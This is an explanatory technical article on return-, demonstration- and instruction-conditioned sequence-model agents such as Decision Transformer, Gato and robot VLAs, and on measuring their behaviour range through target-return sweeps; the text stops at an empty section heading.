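# Mapping what sequence-model agents will do by varying prompts, demonstrations and target returns

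## What are sequence-model agents, and what is their behaviour range?

A sequence-model agent is a program that chooses actions much as a language model chooses words. It uses a neural network that has learned, from a large store of recorded behaviour, to predict the next action in a sequence of observations and actions. An engineer connects the network to a game, simulator or robot, feeds in the sequence so far, and has the machine carry out the predicted action. Researchers have built such agents for Atari games, simulated walking machines and real robot arms.

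The agent's behaviour depends heavily on what else it receives. Some agents take a number that sets how much reward to obtain. Others take a recorded demonstration of the task, and most current robot models take a written instruction. The same network, with its weights unchanged, can play a game well or badly depending on such an input. Anyone who has to judge whether the agent is safe to use therefore needs to know how much of its possible behaviour they can discover by varying these inputs.

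### Trajectories, returns and conditional policies

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. At each step t the environment is in some state sₜ, the agent performs an action aₜ, and the environment hands back a reward rₜ. A *trajectory* is the record of one episode: observations, actions and, where someone logged them, rewards. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. The *return-to-go* is the part of that sum still to come from step t onwards:

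Rₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

where n is the last step. An episode with rewards 2, 0 and 5 has a return of 7, and its returns-to-go are 7, 5 and 5.

A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The *behaviour policy* is the person or program whose actions fill the training records. In *offline* training, the learner gets a fixed set of these records and cannot try actions itself.

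The simplest offline method is behaviour cloning, which copies the policy that produced the recorded data. It works well only if the data come from experts. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a way round this, which is to learn a policy that also takes as input an outcome computed from the rest of the recorded trajectory. Even a bad episode is then a correct example of how to reach the outcome it did reach. When the agent runs, the user specifies the outcome they want.

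All the agents discussed here fit one formula:

π(aₜ | hₜ, c)

Here hₜ is the history of observations and actions up to step t, and c is the condition, which is a target return, a demonstration or an instruction. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions as probable as possible given their histories and conditions. *Conditioning* means choosing c after training, without changing the weights.

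### Decision Transformer: a number as the request

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied this idea with the transformer, the network architecture behind modern language models. They rewrote every recorded trajectory as a sequence of triples:

(R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …, Rₙ, sₙ, aₙ)

Each action comes after its return-to-go and state in the sequence, and a causal mask hides later tokens, so the network predicts a₂ from R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂ and s₂. It receives the last K steps, or 3K tokens, with K between 5 and 50 in the experiments. The training loss compares the predicted action with the recorded one, using squared error for continuous actions such as joint torques and cross-entropy for discrete ones such as button presses.

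During training the returns-to-go come from hindsight, because the episode is already over. When the agent runs, nobody knows the future rewards, so the user's wish takes their place:

1. The user sets a target return, say 10, and the environment supplies its first state. The input is (10, s₁).
2. The network predicts a₁, and the program executes it.
3. The environment returns a new state s₂ and a reward, say 3. The program subtracts the reward from the target and gets 7.
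4. The program appends 7 and s₂. The network now predicts a₂ from (10, s₁, a₁, 7, s₂).
5. The loop repeats until the episode ends, and steps older than the last K drop out of the input.

After the subtraction, the number still stands for the reward still to come, as it always did in training. But the loop doesn't check whether 7 more points are attainable. Chen and colleagues set the target in two Atari games at about five times the highest return in the training data, and the loop runs the same way with such a number as with a modest one. If the agent falls behind, the program doesn't search for a better plan. The remaining target stays high, and the network keeps predicting the kind of action it has learned to associate with a high number.

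The training records can vary widely in quality. For Atari, they were 500,000 steps (1% of a larger archive) from an agent that was still learning to play, so they include both clumsy and competent play. Decision Transformer trains on all of it and relies on the return-to-go to distinguish good play from bad.

### Gato: everything in one token stream

A year later, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) presented Gato in *A Generalist Agent*. This DeepMind system uses one network with the same weights to play Atari, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. To make this possible, they turned every kind of data into one flat sequence of tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes.

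The program splits text into word fragments from a fixed vocabulary and gives each fragment a whole number below 32,000. It cuts images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, ordered row by row, and a small network turns each patch into a vector. Button presses are already whole numbers. For continuous quantities such as joint torques, the program divides the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins and adds 32,000 to the bin number so that these tokens don't overlap with the text tokens. A torque of 0.3 falls into bin 665, counting from zero, and becomes token 32,665. Sensor readings can lie outside that range, so the program first compresses them logarithmically.

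Within each time step the observation tokens come first, then a separator, then the action tokens. The loss counts only text and actions, so Gato learns to predict what an agent does next but is not trained to predict what the camera will show. At run time, the network samples the action one token at a time, the program converts the tokens back into torques or button presses, the environment responds, and the new observation joins the sequence. The network's window holds 1,024 tokens, and one image observation can take up more than a hundred, so the window sometimes covers only a few steps.

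Gato has 1.2 billion parameters, a size Reed and colleagues chose so that the network could control a robot in real time. They report 604 training tasks, which matches the 596 control tasks and eight text and image datasets they list. The control tasks contribute about 63 million episodes and 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers recorded most of this data from specialist reinforcement-learning agents while those agents were training.

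Such records contain a lot of failure. Unlike Decision Transformer's designers, Gato's found it effective to keep only episodes whose return was at least 80% of the expert return for the task, which is the specialist agent's highest average return over a window of many episodes. Gato therefore takes no target return. Instead, it usually receives a demonstration prompt, a piece of a successful episode placed before the current one.

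Decision Transformer learned from poor play, and an auditor may be able to elicit it again by setting a low target return. Gato had much less poor play to learn from, but an episode that earns 80% of the expert return can still include some, and the return doesn't measure conduct that the reward ignores.

### Robot models that take instructions

The third family is vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the name to RT-2, a 2023 Google model that represented robot actions as text tokens. A VLA usually starts as a vision-language model trained on web images and text, and is then trained further on robot trajectories. In the notation above, the history is often just the current camera images and joint positions, the condition c is the instruction,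 and the output is usually a chunk of several future actions.

Some recent VLAs take more than an instruction. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence whose prompt can also state a speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot makes a mistake. Human annotators labelled the training episodes, including failures, for quality and mistakes. The quality score is similar to the return-to-go, but it is a human grade rather than a sum of rewards.

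As of late 2026, the successors to Decision Transformer and Gato are mostly vision-language-action models (VLAs) of three to seven billion parameters, by Kadam and Parsa's count. The leading ones generate smooth, continuous motion, whereas Gato picked each action value from a set of numbered bins. Google DeepMind's newest VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controls humanoid robots while a separate language model supervises its decisions, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026).

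### The behaviour range

Conventional reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible, and the reward, even if badly chosen, is the designers' statement of what they want. A sequence-model agent's training objective contains no such statement. It rewards accurate prediction of recorded actions equally, whether those actions were skilled, clumsy or harmful. *From Play to Policy* (2022) points out that demonstration datasets have typically assumed one expert who performs one task repeatedly in the same way. With such data, an agent that predicts the expert's actions accurately also does what its designers intended. This is no longer true when the records mix hundreds of tasks and all levels of skill.

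The designers' intentions affect the agent's behaviour through which episodes they keep, how they label them, and what condition they supply by default. A user who can edit the prompt can override that default without changing the weights. Reed and colleagues also worry that behaviour such as fighting in an arcade game might transfer to a context where it does not belong, and they call the interaction between Gato's training domains and the situations in which it is evaluated "poorly understood".

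An auditor therefore wants to know the agent's *behaviour range*, which is the set of behaviours it can produce over all the inputs, environments and sampling rules it could meet. A behaviour here is anything an observer could recognise in a run, such as "opens the drawer" or "drives through the closed room". A network like Gato gives every possible action token some probability, however small, so in principle any sequence of actions could occur. A useful definition needs a threshold, so that a behaviour counts as within range only if some combination of input, environment and sampling rule produces it with at least a stated probability, such as one run in a thousand.

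The behaviour range is easy to confuse with three sets of behaviours that are simpler to observe: those that occur in the training data, those that can be produced by conditioning (varying c while everything else stays fixed), and those that have appeared in tests. A toy case shows how much these can differ.

Suppose a delivery robot moves between rooms and loses one point for each move until it reaches the goal G. It can start from either of two entrances, S and T, and it should stay out of room P. The log contains 90 episodes that run S→A→P→G, one that runs S→B→P→G, and ten that run T→A→G. A small Decision Transformer learns from this log. For simplicity, it receives only the current room and the return-to-go, and it always takes the action to which it assigns the highest probability.

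With a target of −3 from S, the robot goes to A, as in 90 of the 91 records that start there. It then has −2 to go, and in the log an agent in A with −2 to go moved on to P, so the robot enters the forbidden room. A target of −2 never occurs in room S in the log, but A is still the natural guess. The robot then has −1 to go, and in the episodes from T an agent in A with −1 to go moves straight to G. The robot therefore takes a route that no episode in the log contains. The route through B has the same return as the common route and is far rarer, so no target return singles it out.

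| Route from S | In the data? | Reachable by choice of target? | Found by a test at −2 only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S→A→P→G | Yes, 90 times | Yes, with −3 | No |
| S→A→G | No | Yes, with −2 | Yes |
| S→B→P→G | Yes, once | No | No |

An auditor who asks only for the best performance would report that this robot stays out of room P. The route through B is still part of the behaviour range, because an operator who switched from always taking the most likely action to random sampling would see it in about one run in 91 at a target of −3.

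Something similar happens in real experiments. Chen and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 random walks through a graph of 20 nodes and had it generate short paths to a goal. Of these paths, 15.8% appeared in no training trajectory; the model had joined pieces of worse ones. In this experiment, unlike their others, the model also had a built-in preference for short paths. An agent can also succeed much more often than the play it was trained on. In a small grid game where the agent must pick up a key in the first room to earn a reward at a door in the last, random play succeeds 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 random episodes, an agent conditioned on return succeeded in 94.6% of runs, while a clone trained on the same episodes without return input succeeded in 1.6%. Someone who had studied only the training episodes, or only the clone, would have expected success to be rare.

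Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on data that included failures, but the default prompt they use at run time always sets quality to 5 and mistake to false. Runs with those settings are the ones that matter to a customer, though they don't show what the robot would do with quality set to 1.

For a model of that size, it is hard even to tell which behaviours are in the training data. Physical Intelligence's robot loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer in 5% of attempts without instructions and in 95% with a person guiding it, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026). The company searched its own training data and found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, and an open-source dataset it had also used contained another robot arm putting a bottle into one. Physical Intelligence concedes that, with such varied data, it can hardly determine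 which tasks are new to the model, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

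## Why does asking for a return change what the agent does?

A target return changes what Decision Transformer does because some actions in the training data are followed by that return more often than others. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Training doesn't favour high returns over low ones.

### Bayes' rule applied to actions

Let β(a | s) be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in situation s, where s includes whatever earlier steps the network receives. Let P(R | s, a) be the share of recorded episodes that go on to collect R after action a, and P(R | s) the same share over all actions. A network that fits the data perfectly predicts

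π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, start their analysis from this formula. It multiplies each action's probability under the behaviour policy by a factor. The factor is above 1 if the requested return follows the action more often than average, and below 1 if less often.

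Suppose that in some state the behaviour policy takes action a 80% of the time and action b 20%. A return of 10 follows a in 10% of cases and b in 60%, so 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20% of the recorded episodes score 10. Of those episodes, 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 60% began with b and 40% with a. With a target of 10, the agent takes the actions in these proportions, so the probability of b rises from 20% to 60%, but the agent still takes a 40% of the time.

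In a deterministic environment, every run that begins with action a reaches the target, even though a led to 10 in only one case in ten. This is because the target also affects every later choice. After a, the network again favours actions that preceded a return of 10 and gives zero probability to any that never did. The same actions always have the same results, so a copy of an episode that scored 10 scores 10 again. A plain clone of the behaviour policy would score 10 in 20% of runs, and an agent that used the target only for its first action would score 10 in 40%.

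Multiplying the formula over all the steps of an episode cancels most of the terms, so the ideal agent produces each sequence of actions as often as it occurs among the recorded episodes with the requested return. If 30% of the recorded episodes that scored 10 passed through a forbidden room, then 30% of the ideal agent's runs with a requested return of 10 will too, provided the program samples actions from the predicted probabilities.

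### When the agent meets the request

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved how far the achieved return can fall short when conditions are less than ideal, for episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Even a perfectly fitted network needs a nearly deterministic environment and a target return that occurs in the data from every starting state. The program must also subtract each reward from the target, as Decision Transformer's does. Then

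average target − average achieved return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here ε is the largest probability, at any step, that chance changes the reward or the next state. α is the share of recorded episodes with the requested return, at the starting state where that share is smallest. H appears twice, once because a random change can occur at each of the H steps and once because a single change can lower the return by up to H points.

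The term 1/α accounts for luck, which an agent doesn't reproduce by copying the actions. If half the recorded episodes earned the target, accidents can explain few of those successes, but if only one in a hundred did, accidents may explain a good part of them. With 10 steps and ε at one in a thousand, the bound is 0.4 points when α is 50%. When α is 1%, the bound is 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the highest possible return. With ε at zero, the ideal agent meets any target that the data contain.

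A trained network only approximates the ideal probabilities, and this adds a second error:

additional shortfall ≤ (C/α) × H² × √(2L)

L is the average mismatch between the network's action probabilities and the true ones, which training tries to reduce. C is the largest factor by which the conditioned agent visits some state more often than that state appears in the data. The network had few examples from such states, so its mistakes there count for more. In this bound α must hold in every state, not only at the start. α matters because L averages over all recorded returns, so a network can have a small L and still be badly wrong about a return that makes up 1% of the records. The part of the error that comes from limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes sixteen times the data.

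The method can fail when the target return is rare in the data, even in a deterministic environment. In one of the paper's examples, the first action leads to one of two branches, and the behaviour policy picks them equally often. On the better branch, each point requires an action that the behaviour policy takes 10% of the time. On the worse branch, each half-point requires an action that it takes 50% of the time. A return of k therefore has probability 0.1ᵏ on the better branch and 0.25ᵏ on the worse one. With a target of 1, the ideal agent enters the worse branch 71% of the time, and with a target of 3 it does so 94% of the time. It favours the better branch only when the target is more than half the number of steps in the episode, which the worse branch can't produce. In episodes of 20 steps, at most one recorded episode in ten billion has such a return.

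The reward labels alone can determine whether return conditioning works. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded random walks of a simulated point around a goal region. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, return-conditioned agents did well. When the reward function put a penalty on a ring around the goal, hardly any walk ended with a positive total, and the agents never learned to earn one.

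### Cloning only the best episodes

If the agent copies the episodes that earned the requested return, one could instead delete the other episodes and clone the rest. Chen and colleagues tested this, calling it percentile behaviour cloning. They sort the episodes by return, keep the top X% of time steps and train an ordinary clone on them. In the formula, "return equal to R" becomes "return at or above the cut-off". If 10 is the highest return in the example above, a clone of the best 20% of episodes also takes b 60% of the time.

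The first row of the table shows their average result over eight datasets of simulated movement, and the rest shows their results on four Atari games. Six of the datasets record walking and come from the D4RL benchmark. Chen and colleagues generated the other two in a similar way for a reaching task. A score of 100 matches an expert policy in the first row and a professional player in the Atari games.

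| Data | Clone of top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All data | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and reaching, average | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 | 56.1 |
| Breakout | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 | 267.5 |
| Pong | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 | 106.1 |
| Qbert | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 | 15.4 |
| Seaquest | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Decision Transformer and cloning the best episodes perform about equally well on walking and reaching. In the key-and-door game, a clone of only the successful episodes opened the door in 95.1% of runs, about as often as Decision Transformer. Cloning does worse on Atari because the dataset is small, and the top tenth contains only 50,000 steps. Chen and colleagues conclude that Decision Transformer learns something useful from episodes unlike the one it has to produce. They also point out that one can find the best percentage of episodes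 to clone only by running the agent, though in practice the same is true of the best target return.

More recent evidence favours the simpler method when the reward comes only at the end of the episode. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, modified nine D4RL datasets to have this kind of reward and cloned the top 10% of episodes with a small network. The clone beat Decision Transformer on seven of the nine, with an average score of 78.2 against 75.4, and trained in about a third of the time. The gap in average score is smaller than the typical spread between training runs, about 6 points, so it is safer to conclude only that the clone was no worse. Their explanation, which fits the formula, is that with such rewards the return-to-go does little more than label each episode as good or bad.

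Equal scores don't make the two methods equivalent for an auditor, because only the conditioned network has also learned the poor episodes.

### Is it the transformer or the conditioning?

Decision Transformer differs from a simple clone in receiving a return and in using a transformer that reads the recent history. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) removed the second difference by using a two-layer network with no memory. The network receives the current state and a desired average reward, and learns to predict the recorded action.

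On D4RL's walking tasks, this network averaged 54.7. Decision Transformer averaged 57.0, cloning the top 10% of the data by return averaged 56.2, and cloning all the data averaged 39.6. Most of the improvement over plain cloning therefore comes from selecting by return, and the transformer adds about two points.

That result doesn't hold in Atari games. When Chen and colleagues cut the history to a single step, Decision Transformer's score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong. They hypothesize that recent history helps the network identify which of the many policies in the data it is imitating.

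The choice of condition can greatly affect how well an agent performs, and a target return can make it do far worse than simple imitation. In a simulated kitchen where a robot arm has to complete several chores, Emmons and colleagues' agent scored 1.0 when conditioned on reward and 54.0 when conditioned on the finished state of the kitchen. An agent that simply imitated, with no condition, scored 51.5.

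### Joining good pieces of different episodes

When Emmons and colleagues trained a network on data from one mediocre and one expert walking policy, it could reproduce either level of skill but nothing in between, as one would expect from a method that selects among recorded episodes. Because it selects among episodes, the agent also struggles with *trajectory stitching*, which means combining the good first half of one episode with the good second half of another.

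Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a minimal example. Some recorded episodes start in room X with a random first move, always take the wrong exit if they reach junction J, and all score 0. Other episodes start in room Y, go to J and take the right exit for 1 point. Together, the episodes include every move needed to get from X to the reward, but no episode from X ever scored 1, so a target of 1 is undefined there. With a target of 0, the agent starting from X reaches J half the time. Its return-to-go is still 0 at that point, so it takes the wrong exit, as the recorded episodes with that return-to-go did.

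Conventional value-based methods solve this with dynamic programming. They record that J is worth 1 point, wherever the episode began, and pass that value back to the move from X to J. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says Decision Transformer's central limitation is that it lacks such a step. Memory of the episode makes the problem worse, because the network has no example of an agent that came from X and then took the right exit. *GAS* (2026) says more generally that a history of poor actions leads such models to predict more of them.

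The delivery robot described earlier was able to join two routes, S→A and A→G, because it received only the current room and the return-to-go, and because A was the usual first move from S. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated maze. A memoryless network joined two kinds of episode almost as well as dynamic programming did, while Decision Transformer failed completely. When they added episodes that headed the wrong way from the start, the memoryless network failed too, because it had reached the junction by copying the usual moves in its training data, and the target return had only helped it from there.

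AntMaze, a common test, is a set of D4RL tasks in which a four-legged robot must cross a maze. In tests by Emmons and colleagues, Decision Transformer scored 1.0 and 0.6 on the two medium-sized datasets. *QHyer* (2026) attributes such failures to the reward arriving only at the goal. Every failed episode then has the same return-to-go, so it can't be used to tell which of them cont

ain a useful segment. But a policy cloned from only the successful episodes scored 42.1 and 37.2 on the same data. By Bayes' rule, asking Decision Transformer for success should give much the same policy. Much of its failure must therefore come from a poor fit or a badly chosen target, not from an inability to join pieces of different episodes.

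*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) resets the target at every step to a second model's estimate of the highest return-to-go in the data from the current state, instead of subtracting the reward received from the previous target. In the junction example, the target would be 0 in X and 1 in J, so the agent would succeed in half its runs. In theory, a version that looks several steps ahead can find the best policy that the data support. On nine D4RL walking datasets, the one-step method raised a memoryless network's average score from 58.2, with the best of three fixed targets, to 66.9. The gain with Decision Transformer was under two points, and the memoryless version still scored 0.5 or less on the medium AntMaze data.

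Other researchers replace the return with a judgement of each action. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model from Physical Intelligence whose input includes the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". A separate network estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds, and an action gets the positive label if it improves that outlook by more than a set threshold. A good movement can therefore get the positive label even in a failed episode. Bayes' rule applies as before, with the label in place of the return. On espresso making and varied laundry, the final system more than doubled the number of successes per hour, although it also learned from new practice and human corrections. The training data also included the negative label, so by the same rule one could ask for actions that the separate network rated as poor by changing one word.

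The problem remains open for agents that take a plain return. *DaCe-DT* (2026) still describes them as unable to adjust the target at the junction between two episodes. Larger networks might help. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025), Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues had agents carry boxes across a grid. Some agents that practised moving two of three boxes could later move all three, even without dynamic programming, and larger networks did better. In a harder test that required two familiar moves in a row, even the dynamic-programming agent's success rate fell to 0% with four boxes. These agents learned value functions from live practice, so the result doesn't transfer directly to Decision Transformer. Still, it would be risky for an auditor to assume that a larger return-conditioned model can't combine behaviours that appear only separately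 in its records.

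## Does the agent achieve the return it is asked for?

Bayes' rule predicts how a perfectly fitted agent responds to a target return, but a trained network's behavior may match the target only loosely or not depend on it at all. Researchers can test this directly with a sweep, in which they request many different returns and measure what the agent collects.

### How to run a sweep and read the result

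1. List the returns of the training episodes, if the records are available, and note which returns are common, which are rare and how high they go.
2. Choose a grid of target returns that covers this range evenly and extends some way past the top.
3. Run many episodes at each target, and keep the starting states, the weights and the rule for choosing actions the same throughout.
4. Plot the achieved return against the requested one, showing individual runs as well as their average.

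The grid should include low targets, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns can make the agent imitate mediocre play. The plot should mark targets above the highest recorded return separately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training doesn't constrain what the agent does with a target far above any return in its data, so the results depend on how the network extrapolates.

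The table shows five invented agents, each given target returns of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the target and the achieved return. The rank correlation is 1 if every higher target brings a higher return, and 0 if the order of the targets is unrelated to the order of the returns.

| Shape of the curve | Achieved returns | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation |
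|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Shallow line | 0, 12.5, 25, 37.5, 50 | 25 | 1 |
| Plateau | 0, 25, 50, 50, 50 | 15 | 0.89 |
| Flat line | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 30 | Undefined |
| Reversal | 0, 25, 50, 25, 0 | 30 | 0 |

A diagonal means the agent achieves the return it is asked for. A plateau means the agent has reached the most it can earn, and higher targets change nothing. A reversal means the agent performs worse when the target rises beyond some point, so its behaviour at high targets can't be predicted from its behaviour at moderate ones. A flat line means the agent earns the same return whatever the target. It doesn't show that the agent has only one way of behaving, because a different starting state or history might bring out others.

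The flat line and the reversal have the same error, and the shallow line has a perfect rank correlation although the agent achieves only half of what the user asks for. A report therefore needs the plot, the error and the rank correlation together. It also needs the spread of the runs at each target. If half the runs at a target of 50 earn 0 and the other half earn 100, their average is 50 but every run misses the target by 50. The number of runs limits how precisely one can read the curve. If single runs typically vary by 10 points around their average, the average of 30 runs is uncertain by about 2 points.

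### The first curves, and the attention explanation

Chen and colleagues published the first such curves for Decision Transformer in 2021, plotting the average return over a wide range of targets. Requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task. In Pong and in two simulated walking tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker, the curve lay almost exactly on the diagonal. In Seaquest, the agent could use targets above the return of the best episode in its data, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that it can sometimes extrapolate. Both Decision Transformer and an earlier method, described in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019), trained only on returns that had occurred in their data, so training doesn't guarantee such success.

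Results three years later were less favourable. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) wanted game opponents and animated figures whose skill a developer could set with one number. They tested seven evenly spaced target returns, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of returns in the training episodes. They trained three copies of each agent and ran 100 episodes per target in the walking tasks and 10 in Atari.

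In one task, which uses a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, Decision Transformer collected far more return than it was asked for at every target. The agent kept earning reward at about the same rate after it reached its target. As a result, the remaining target (the original target minus the reward collected so far) fell in an almost straight line and ended well below zero.

Tanaka and colleagues trace this to attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. For each token i, the network computes a weight αᵢⱼ for every token j up to and including i, and then forms the mixture

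zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, with Σⱼ αᵢⱼ = 1

where vⱼ is the content of token j. Because the weights add up to one, the return tokens compete with the state and action tokens. In the first attention layer of the Ant agent, the state tokens got most of the weight and the return tokens got very little, so little information about the target reached the part of the network that predicts the action.

A small weight doesn't prove a small influence, since the content it multiplies may be large. Changing the network is a better test. Return-Aligned Decision Transformer takes the returns out of the main sequence and brings them back in two ways:

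- A separate attention step lets each state or action token look only at return tokens. The weights still add up to one, but now they all go to returns.
- At each time step, a small network turns the current return-to-go into a scale and a shift, and applies them to the state and action tokens of that step.

The next table gives the mean absolute error of Decision Transformer, then of the redesigned agent. Targets are scaled so that the lowest in each dataset is 0 and the highest is 100. "Medium" data come from a single policy of moderate skill. "Medium-replay" data are everything an agent recorded while learning to reach that level, and "medium-expert" data are half moderate and half expert play.

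| Training data | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 23.2 → 3.5 | 7.2 → 1.8 | 12.2 → 4.4 | 8.1 → 4.0 |
| Medium-expert | 22.0 → 9.2 | 17.0 → 10.6 | 12.9 → 4.8 | 17.2 → 11.0 |
| Medium | 37.3 → 26.3 | 36.9 → 36.3 | 16.3 → 6.5 | 23.6 → 10.8 |

The redesign cut the error by 44.6% across these tasks and by 65.5% across four Atari games. The paper's introduction gives 54.9% and 34.4% instead, but those figures don't match its tables and are close to the share of the error that remained. On the medium-replay data, the scale-and-shift step reduced the error more than the separate attention step did. In Ant, the error was 19% of Decision Transformer's with the scale-and-shift step alone, 42% with the attention step alone, and 15% with both.

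These results support the attention explanation for Ant with medium-replay data, where the redesign cut the error by 85% without any change to the data. They also suggest the explanation is incomplete, because the redesign barely changed the error in HalfCheetah with medium data. Both agents had an error of about 36 on that test, worse than the 28.6 an agent would get by ignoring the target and always earning a return in the middle of the range.

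### Returns that are rare in the data

Tanaka and colleagues blame the remaining failures on the data. Nearly all the episodes in the medium datasets for Ant and HalfCheetah have similar returns, and they suspect that the networks overfit to that narrow range. This is plausible because, when one policy produced all the records, the next action can already be predicted well from the current state and recent actions. The return-to-go then adds little information, and the network can reach a low training loss without using it.

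Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, tested the effect of rare returns directly. They deleted part of the best episodes from the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker, retrained the agents and tested them again across a range of target returns. Decision Transformer often missed the target where little data remained. A model trained to fill in randomly hidden parts of trajectories usually came closer to it.

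Their own system, called Doctor, adds a check before each action. It has a transformer that proposes actions and a second output that estimates the return to be expected after a given action. At each step:

1. The program draws N numbers close to the current target g, and the transformer proposes one action for each.
2. The second output estimates the value of every proposed action.
3. The program executes the action whose estimated value is closest to g.
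4. It subtracts the reward from the target, as Decision Transformer's program does, and repeats.

This can miss in two ways: none of the proposals may be worth about g, or the estimates may be wrong. Let ρ be the gap between g and the true value of the best proposal, and let ε be the largest error in any estimate. Then

|g − true value of the chosen action| ≤ ρ + 2ε

The best proposal's estimated value is at most ρ + ε from the target. The chosen proposal's estimate is at least as close, and its true value is within ε of that estimate, so the chosen action misses the target by at most ρ + 2ε. With a target of 50, a best proposal worth 47 and estimates accurate to within 2 points, it misses by at most 7. A larger N reduces ρ but does not reduce ε. In a test with N between 2 and 300, the curve for Hopper moved closer to the diagonal as N grew.

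With medium data, removing the check raised the mean absolute error from 12.0 to 28.6 in Walker, from 16.2 to 26.2 in HalfCheetah and from 10.4 to 12.9 in Hopper. Each figure averages three training runs that varied widely, so the Hopper difference could be due to chance. The bound also covers only a single decision. Over a whole episode, chance and repeated estimation errors add up, and Pei and colleagues expect a closer match only as a trend.

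Even with the check, the agent can miss low targets. In a maze where the agent earns more the closer it stays to a goal, Pei and colleagues show one run each for targets of 10, 40 and 80. The agent earned 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2. They present this as an illustration of control, and higher targets did produce higher returns, but the runs would not show an auditor how the agent behaves when it earns 10.

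### Flat curves in HalfCheetah

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports the most detailed sweep. Yang and Zhang moved the target in steps of 100 points and ran 30 episodes at each. In HalfCheetah, targets ran from −280 to 12,135, which makes about 125 targets and 3,750 episodes for each trained agent. The returns that Decision Transformer and several of its successors achieved in HalfCheetah hardly changed with the target.

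Yang and Zhang summarise each curve by its root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. They first average the runs at each target, so the error leaves out the spread between runs. They use D4RL's standard scale, on which an expert scores 100, and their HalfCheetah targets range from 0 to 100. Decision Transformer's error was 29.2 with medium data and 30.9 with medium-replay data.

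Those numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison. Decision Transformer's best score with medium data is about 43. An agent that earned 43 at every target would have an error of 30. An agent that met every target up to 43 exactly and earned 43 at every higher target would still have an error of 25, because more than half the targets in the grid are higher than it can earn. Decision Transformer's error is 29.2, close to that of the agent that ignores the target. With medium-replay data, where its best score is about 37, the two comparison agents would have errors of 32 and 29. Decision Transformer's error of 30.9 is between them and is weak evidence of how well it follows the targets it could meet.

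Some agents with higher benchmark scores follow the target return less closely. Two methods train the network to prefer actions with a high estimated value, and their average errors over nine datasets were 34.2 and 32.8, against 21.4 for Decision Transformer. In Walker with medium-expert data, one of them had an error of 63.7, about the same as an agent that scored 107 at every target. Yang and Zhang explain that such training pushes the agent towards the actions it estimates to be best, whatever return the user requests. A benchmark score for the best performance therefore doesn't show how much of an agent's behaviour a sweep will uncover.

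Their repair, Q-ALIGN DT, uses value estimates to enforce an order. During training, the program shifts all the returns-to-go in the input by a random amount δ and compares the action the network predicts with the shift, a′, to the one it predicts without it, a. A second network, the critic Q, estimates how much return each action leads to. If the higher request leads to the action with the lower estimate, the training loss grows by

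|Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)|

and if the order is right, nothing happens. A variant that kept pushing the two values apart even when they were already in order made the Hopper and Walker agents collapse. The critic also has to know about better behaviour than the data mostly contain, so it learns from the actions that the agent proposes when the program asks for more than the recorded return.

The average error fell from 21.4 to 9.1, mostly because of the ordering penalty, which reduced it to 12.8 on its own. Yang and Zhang also changed the attention layers, but that change alone reduced the error only to 19.3. In HalfCheetah with medium data, the error fell to 12.4 and the best score rose to 65. An agent that followed every target perfectly up to 65 would still have an error of about 12, so nearly all of the remaining error comes from targets that this agent can't reach.

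The repair is limited by how accurately the critic estimates returns. In Hopper, the critic's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the returns the agent earned. In two AntMaze tasks, where the agent is rewarded only at the goal, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.26.

### Why the early and later results differ

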